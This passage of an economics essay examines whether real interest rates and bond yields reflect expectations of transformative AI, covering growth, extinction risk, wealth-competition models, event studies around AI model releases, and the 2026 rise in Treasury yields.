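| Changes over five years | 0.40 to 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.89 |

Every estimate is positive, and the average for the changes is 0.53. But changes in growth forecasts account for at most a tenth of the variation in changes in real rates. Correlations also can't rule out a third factor that moves both. Chow and colleagues planned to test for this by treating news of valuable patents as surprises about growth, but the 2023 draft contains no results. A later version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2024), concludes from the cross-country data that higher growth expectations cause higher long-term real rates.

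An effect of 0.53 is about half what the formula predicts when γ is 1, but the difference hardly matters if the probability of a boom is small. In the example, a 10% chance of a boom adds 0.33 percentage points to the 30-year yield when γ is 0.53, compared with 0.35 when γ is 1, because an extra dollar is still worth very little to people made that rich by a boom. The bigger worry is that the main estimates leave out any survey in which the growth forecast had moved by more than half a point since the last one, while transformative AI would mean a jump of about 28 points.

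### Do people who fear extinction save less?

Nobody has good data on how interest rates respond to a risk of extinction, so Chow and colleagues rely on studies of people who learn they may die early or live longer. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi and raised life expectancy there, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to about 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

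These results support the idea that people invest less in their future when they expect it to be shorter, but they are only indirect evidence about interest rates. Someone who skips college because of Huntington's may invest the money elsewhere and leave it to a child. Cold War surveys are closer to the case of extinction, but Chow and colleagues give conflicting accounts of them. According to their forum post, people who thought nuclear war was more likely saved less, but their 2023 draft describes mostly the opposite.

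People also might not bother to change their plans. Suppose someone has $5 million to spend over 50 years, ignores interest, and learns of a 50% chance that the world will end in five years. If γ is 1, the best plan is to spend about $182,000 a year for the first five years and half that afterwards, instead of $100,000 a year throughout. This is a large change, but the benefit is equivalent to having only 3% more to spend every year. Many people would not change their spending that much for so small a benefit, particularly if their friends didn't believe the danger was real.

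People enjoy what they spend today whether or not the world ends later, so a risk of extinction gives them a reason to save less. The objection that money is useful only if humanity survives, and that a sensible person should therefore plan only for survival, fails as it stands because it overlooks this. Inertia is a better objection. People may not act on their fears, which would weaken the effect on yields, although a few large investors who did act could make up for many who didn't.

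### What if a richer future still needs money?

Economic growth brings new and better products as well as more of the old ones. In *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, Decker (2025) gives the example of television, which became both cheaper and much better. If AI leads to products worth waiting for, a dollar may buy more happiness in the future than it does today. People would then save more, and interest rates would fall.

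Chow and colleagues accept a milder version of this. They cite work by the economist Philip Trammell showing that a steady supply of new goods can keep the value of an extra dollar high however much people consume. Something similar happens if people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, because a boom that lifts all incomes equally leaves nobody feeling richer. In either case, a boom would add nothing to the yield in the example, but a risk of extinction would still add as much as before.

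Decker's version works only if an extra dollar becomes more valuable as people grow richer, which is a much stronger assumption. Past growth also brought new goods, such as television, yet Chow and colleagues find that real rates rise with expected growth. AI could change the mix of growth enough to break that pattern, but Decker doesn't estimate how likely this is.

### Who gets the gains?

The formula assumes that everyone faces the same future. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built two models that drop this assumption, and they give opposite results.

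*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that AI will take over all human work and that the wages people used to earn will go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of the AI labour depends on how much capital it owns when transformative AI arrives. In the baseline, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour. In the model, growth rises to 30% a year once transformative AI arrives.

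Households respond by racing to accumulate capital. The one-year interest rate is 9.85% with the arrival dates forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, and 16.34% with those from the forecasting platform Metaculus, which give more weight to the next few years. Without the race, it would be about 3% in both cases. The 30-year rate is a little over 12% with either forecast, compared with 7.2% and 5.7% from expected growth alone. If control of AI depends even more strongly on wealth, one-year rates reach 18.5%.

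In the model, a rush to save raises interest rates, even though more saving normally lowers them. This happens because only capital, such as shares in companies, gives a household a claim on AI labour. Bonds don't, so households will hold them only if they pay a much higher rate. At a lower rate, every household would borrow to buy more capital. Since all households save more, none gets ahead of the others, and they all give up consumption for nothing.

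The result depends heavily on that difference between bonds and capital. If bonds also counted in the competition for wealth, they would need no extra return, and their yield would fall with the return on capital as savings accumulated. The model also has households saving about 80% of all output at first, which Maresca calls extreme. The model is better evidence that competition for wealth could raise rates than it is of how much rates would rise.

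In Maresca's second model, from 2026, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*. The equity premium, the extra return shareholders expect over safe bonds, widens from 6 percentage points to more than 20. Yields on bonds of every maturity fall slightly, even if the economy adopts AI very quickly.

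As Andrews and Farboodi explain, AI in this model shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. The people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds own few of these assets, and AI may also make their work less valuable, so their consumption can fall even while the economy grows faster. A bond pays them whether or not they lose their jobs to AI, so they buy bonds as insurance and accept a low return. In the simple formula, with ρ at 1% and γ at 1, a real rate of zero means that bondholders expect their own consumption to shrink by about 1% a year.

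In 2023, Chow and colleagues considered the objection that interest rates might not rise if AI enriched only a few people, and thought it overrated. Asset prices roughly reflect investors' views weighted by their wealth, so the few who expected to become extremely rich would influence prices most. They would want to spend early, which would raise interest rates. Chow and colleagues also argued that growth above 30% a year would have to benefit nearly everyone.

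The second reply is weaker against a model with 11% growth. The first depends on whether the rich can act on their expectations in the bond market. With safe rates near zero and shares expected to return 20 percentage points more, shareholders have a strong incentive to borrow and buy more shares, which would push the safe rate back up. Maresca's result therefore holds only if something restrains them, such as the risk of ruin or borrowing limits. Both exist in real markets, but nobody knows whether they are strong enough to cancel the effect of much faster growth.

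### Other ways AI could move rates

Andrews and Farboodi describe two more mechanisms that could lower yields. Wealthy households save a larger share of their income than others, so if AI makes them richer, even without making anyone poorer, they will save more and put some of it into bonds. Faster growth would also raise tax revenue, which would make US government debt safer. Lenders might then accept a lower yield on Treasuries because they see less risk of not being repaid, even if there is no change in how people value the future.

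If AI makes new equipment and data centres more profitable, companies will want to borrow more to invest in them, and that raises real interest rates even if households never think about the long-term future.

Central bankers also disagree about how AI will affect interest rates. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) contrasts two Federal Reserve officials' views on the neutral rate, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Michael Barr, a governor, expects AI to raise the neutral rate by increasing investment and reducing saving, and has modestly raised his own estimate of it. Kevin Warsh, the chair, thinks AI will hold down costs and inflation, allowing the Federal Reserve to keep real rates lower for some time without overheating the economy. Warsh's argument is about the rates the central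 bank can set while productive capacity is expanding, so it is a poor guide to 30-year yields, which depend much more on what people expect their lives to be like decades from now.

### What an unchanged yield can hide

The forces that raise yields and those that lower them can cancel out. Return to the 30-year bond that yields 3.0%, and suppose investors see a 10% chance of a boom or extinction. Suppose they also see a 10% chance that AI will leave bondholders consuming half of what they otherwise would. With γ at 1, the bond's payment is worth twice as much to them in that future. Compared with a world without transformative AI, its expected value is

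0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.

The bond still costs $41 and still yields 3.0%. Investors who see a one-in-five chance that AI will transform their lives would pay the same price as investors who had never heard of it. If the chance of halved consumption were 20% instead of 10%, the yield would fall to 2.7%, even though investors would then think transformative AI more likely.

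## Have bond markets priced in transformative AI?

At the end of 2022, 10-year and 30-year inflation-linked US government bonds both yielded 1.6%. In autumn 2021, Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%, so its buyers accepted losing purchasing power every year for 50 years. In January 2023, Chow and colleagues concluded from such low yields that either transformative AI was probably decades away or bond investors were badly wrong about it.

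To work out how high yields should have been, they put several AI forecasts into a version of the interest-rate formula that allows for uncertainty. They assumed transformative AI would have a 15% chance of causing extinction and an 85% chance of raising growth to 30% a year. Their main forecast, based on Ajeya Cotra's work, gave a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043.

| Chance of transformative AI | Added to the 30-year real yield |
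|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

Investors who believed either of the last two forecasts would not have lent for 30 years at 1.6%. The calculation is much weaker evidence against the smaller probabilities, because even with no chance of transformative AI, the model gives a real yield of 2.8%, 1.2 points more than the bonds paid. Chow and colleagues attribute this gap to factors the model omits, such as saving for emergencies, and rely only on the differences between forecasts. But an error of 1.2 points could hide the effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. The yields were therefore good evidence that few investors expected transformative AI within ten years, but only weak evidence that they gave it no chance within twenty.

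### How did the bet on rising rates turn out?

Anyone who thought the market was wrong could bet against it. Chow and colleagues suggested selling short LTPZ, a fund that holds long-term inflation-linked Treasuries. A short seller borrows an asset, sells it and hopes to buy it back for less. Bond prices fall when yields rise, and a bond's duration gives the approximate percentage fall for each one-percentage-point rise in yields. LTPZ has a duration of about 20 years, so it would lose about 60% of its value if real yields rose by three percentage points.

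They also listed funds that bet against ordinary long-term Treasuries. They estimated that one of these, which triples the bet, would gain 162% from the same rise. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, had said publicly that he was or had been betting against 30-year government bonds.

Yields rose, but by less than three percentage points. The 30-year real yield averaged 2.58% in December 2025, according to the official data series *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (ALFRED). It reached 2.973% at an auction in August 2026, the highest in nearly 25 years, according to TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). The Treasury had first sold the same bond six months earlier at 2.473%, and the bond's price before inflation adjustments had since fallen to about $88 per $100 of face value.

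From the end of 2022 to that auction, the 30-year real yield rose by about 1.4 percentage points. A bond with a duration of 20 would have fallen in price by roughly 27%. A short seller would have made less than this, because they would have owed the bond's lender the interest and the inflation adjustments. Real interest of about 2% a year would have cost them about 7% over the period, though they would also have earned interest on the cash from the sale.

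So the bet probably made money, but that doesn't mean investors came to expect transformative AI soon. A short seller of bonds profits when yields rise, whatever the reason. Chow and colleagues themselves attributed the two-point rise during 2022 to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks' response.

### Could bond investors be wrong about AI?

The efficient market hypothesis is the main reason to take the 2023 yields seriously as a forecast. Chow and colleagues estimated that if long-term yields were three percentage points too low, at least $1 trillion in the value of US government debt was at stake, and investors compete hard for much smaller sums.

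Share prices have sometimes reflected facts nobody had announced. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, traders seem to have identified the company responsible before investigators published anything definite. In 1954, shares in lithium producers rose 461% after the US announced its first hydrogen bomb tests, although the government was keeping lithium's role in the bomb secret. In both cases, however, a few companies stood to gain or lose soon, whereas someone with a better forecast of AI in 2045 may have to wait many years before other investors agree.

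Investors who bet that real yields will rise can lose a lot of money while they wait. If real yields fall by one percentage point before they rise, the LTPZ fund gains about 20%, and an investor who has bet three times their capital against it loses about 60% of that capital. A fund manager who makes this bet might lose money or clients years before the forecast comes true. Investors who think transformative AI is likely may therefore make only small bets, and if few bond investors think about it, those bets may not be enough to move yields.

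Extinction raises a different problem because nobody would be left to collect the winnings. Chow and colleagues reply that a bet on rising rates pays off as soon as other investors become worried, which could be years before any catastrophe. The bet fails only if AI goes from harmless to lethal so quickly that the market never reacts. They also suggest that investors could profit without waiting for the market by borrowing now and spending the money. If you see a 50% chance that humanity will die out within a year and you borrow $10 at zero interest, you expect to repay only $5, so borrowing is attractive at any rate below 100%.

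That reply works better as advice to a philanthropist than as a defence of market efficiency. Few people can borrow for 30 years at the rate the US Treasury pays, and lenders limit the amount, so their loans would do little to push up Treasury yields. Large funds can bet on a much bigger scale, but waiting for the bet to pay off is costly. These limits matter most for forecasts several decades ahead. If investors in 2023 had widely believed that AI would transform the world within five years, the yields consistent with that belief would have been so much higher than actual yields that even cautious investors should have acted on the difference.

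### Do yields move when companies release new AI models?

In an event study, researchers compare how prices move in a short window around a piece of news with how they move at other times. This avoids the question of how high yields ought to be. If investors think AI could transform the economy, news of faster progress should affect government bonds as well as technology shares.

Andrews and Farboodi applied this method to 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. In the July 2026 version of their paper, they tracked yields on ordinary and inflation-linked Treasuries for 15 or 30 trading days on either side of each release. Over the longer window, yields at some maturities fell by more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) on average, and yields were still lower six weeks after the release.

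They also sorted the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters had moved their median date for general AI earlier or later. The date moved earlier around the time of 17 releases, which they call good news about the speed of progress, and later around the time of the other 13.

To check whether the movements could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same calendar years. A second test kept the pattern of release dates but shifted the yields forwards or backwards. The p-values below, corrected for the number of bonds tested, give the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05.

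| Releases | Trading days either side | Random dates | Shifted yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All 30 | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 with good news | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| 17 with good news | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 with bad news | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| 13 with bad news | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

The evidence is fairly strong for good-news releases over the shorter window and weak elsewhere. Removing any one release left the results much the same, so they don't depend on GPT-4 alone, which OpenAI released four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. Removing two or three could make the result statistically insignificant, although yields still fell. The effect at long maturities remained after controlling for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

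Other results are puzzling. Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Leaks could explain part of that, since some outsiders test models early, but the evaluator METR received GPT-4.5 only seven days before the public did. Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500 mostly moved no differently around releases than at other times. It would be odd for AI news to move government bond prices but not shares in the main supplier of AI chips, though a share price can stay the same if other changes offset higher expected profits.

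### What could falling yields mean?

Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around AI model releases, whereas most people who think transformative AI would affect yields expect good news about AI to raise them. In a simple model where everyone shares the same future, falling yields mean that investors expect slower consumption growth or think extreme outcomes, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, are less likely. The average release would have lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the total is 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of probability.

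The figure for extreme outcomes is very hard to believe. For the yearly chance to fall by 2.93 percentage points, it must have started at 2.93% or higher. A chance that high would have added about three points to real yields, but the 30-year real yield was only 1.6% at the end of 2022.

Andrews and Farboodi also compared ordinary and inflation-linked bonds that mature on the same date. Since money has no value after either extreme outcome, a change in the chance of either outcome should affect both prices equally. But ordinary bonds rose in price relative to inflation-linked ones, mainly at maturities of nine years or more. Something else must have changed too, possibly investors' expectations of long-run inflation.

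Andrews and Farboodi therefore consider models in which AI lowers safe interest rates, for instance by making bondholders poorer or the government's debt safer. They find little support for the idea that the debt became safer, because the cost of insuring against a US government default did not fall consistently around releases. None of the explanations accounts for why yields would fall on good news but not rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news may not have been bad overall. Around some of those releases, Metaculus forecasters became more confident that human-level AI would arrive before 2040.

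They conclude that investors take the possibility of economy-wide effects from AI seriously. The data show only that yields tended to fall around these dates. Attributing the fall to AI requires assuming that nothing else unusual was moving yields at the time, and the next study gives some reason to doubt that.

### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in the original study were closed, so their developers keep them private and sell access. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The expanded sample has 24 closed and 23 open models, and the added developers include Meta, Alibaba and the French company Mistral.

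In the simplest calculation, long-term yields fell by about 10 basis points around the typical closed release and rose by about 10 around the typical open one. When Björkegren combined the two kinds of release, the effect was close to zero. The gap between open and closed releases was among the clearest results. The rise around open releases was less certain, because in some tests it was hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields.

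Investors may expect closed models to enrich a few technology companies and open ones to spread the gains more widely. Open models could also lead many ordinary companies to borrow for their own computing equipment, which would raise yields. But the two kinds of model use similar technology, and Björkegren warns that their release dates may have coincided with different market conditions. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved Metaculus forecasts earlier and those that moved them later, the split that gave Andrews and Farboodi their strongest result.

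According to Björkegren, an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper implied that the releases of 2023 and 2024 had left long-term yields 1.5 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been. That total no longer holds once open models are included. The July 2026 version still finds falling yields, but its similar figure of 1.47 points is for expected consumption growth. The 30-year real yield was about a percentage point higher in December 2025 than at the end of 2022, so rises at other times must have outweighed any falls around releases.

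The studies share a weakness that better statistics can't fully fix. Andrews and Farboodi's sample covers roughly 790 trading days, but its thirty release windows add up to 930 days at 31 days each and 1,830 at 61 days each, so many days fall in the windows of several releases. To separate the releases' effects, the researchers have to assume that each release has the same effect and that the effects add together. A 10-basis-point movement is also small for the bond market. Between November 6 and 16, 2026, the ten-year real yield rose 29 basis points, from 2.63% to 2.92%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). A few such swings near release dates could produce much of the measured effect.

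### Why did yields rise in 2026?

The ten-year Treasury yield rose from 4.18% at the start of 2026 to 5.34% around the start of October, when the 30-year yield was 5.69%. These are nominal yields, which include compensation for expected inflation, but *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the increase from late February to September was in real yields. The ten-year real yield averaged 2.18% in June and 2.78% in October, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*.

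On December 3 the ten-year Treasury yielded 5.08% and its inflation-linked counterpart 2.95% (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). The difference, 2.13 percentage points, is roughly the average inflation that investors expect over the next ten years. Consumer prices had risen 4.1% in the year to October, so investors seem to expect inflation to fall.

This counts against the simplest inflation explanation, in which lenders demand more because they expect prices to keep rising quickly. Inflation may still have raised real yields indirectly. CBS News' *Why the bond market is freaking out* describes investors' fear that the Federal Reserve would have to raise interest rates to bring inflation down, and TipsWatch attributes the original shock to the war in Iran. But higher central-bank rates should mostly affect yields over the next few years, and would not easily explain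 a lasting rise in 30-year real yields.

Faster expected growth would raise real yields directly. JPMorgan Private Bank reads the higher yields as a sign of rising productivity. Andrews and Farboodi cite work by Wachter and Wachter that infers high, though very uncertain, growth expectations from technology companies' spending on AI. The rise in real yields fits this explanation, but the event studies do not, because they did not find that good news about AI pushed yields up. Those studies cover only the years to 2025, however, and investors may have changed their minds since.

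Borrowing to build data centres can also raise yields, even if nobody expects AI to be transformative. ING's economists estimate that AI explains about a fifth of the rise in yields. A fifth of the whole increase from 4.18% to 5.34% would be 0.23 percentage points. If fear of extinction were the only cause, investors would need to see only about a 2% chance of it within ten years for yields to rise by that much.

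The economist Robin Brooks thinks public deficits matter much more. *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (Brooks, 2026) compares how much each part of the US economy saves and borrows. During the technology boom of the early 2000s, companies outside finance borrowed more than they saved. In the first quarter of 2026 they were still net savers, while the government was borrowing very heavily.

The comparison is useful for judging size, but it doesn't rule out an effect from AI. Even if companies still save more than they borrow, a smaller surplus leaves less money for everyone else to borrow, which raises yields. His figures also end in March, before most of the increase in real yields. Brooks's deficit explanation is that investors fear the government will let inflation reduce the value of its debts. If that fear were driving yields, the gap between nominal and real yields should be wide,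 but it is only 2.13 points. Heavy government borrowing could still raise real yields by absorbing savings.

### The November test

AI shares fell in early November, when investors began to worry about limits on data centres. Brooks argued in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) that if the AI boom had been holding up long-term yields, they should have fallen too. But the yield that bond prices imply for a ten-year loan starting in ten years did not fall that week, and he concluded that deficits were holding yields up.

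But two-year and ten-year yields did fall. On November 6, 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.90%, Erasing the Autumn Spike* (2026) put the ten-year yield at 4.90%, down 5 basis points on the day. This is roughly what we would expect if data-centre borrowing affects rates for the next few years but not those in the 2040s. Brooks's second piece of evidence against a large role for AI is that the two-year yield rose 5 basis points on news that US employers had added 165,000 jobs, when forecasters expected 70,000. He thinks that if growth depended heavily on AI, the yield should have risen less than usual for such a surprise, but it rose more than usual.

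One week is a small sample, and the midterm elections that preceded the drop may also have changed investors' expectations about the deficit. The test is even less informative about transformative AI, since the elections provided no news about what AI systems can do.

The fall in yields was also brief, and by December 1 the ten-year yield was back above 5%. *10-year Treasury yield pushes back above 5%* (Once, 2026) attributes the rise to stronger jobs data and a recovery in share prices. An AI boom would make shares and yields rise together, but so would ordinary good news about the economy, which leads investors to sell bonds and buy shares.
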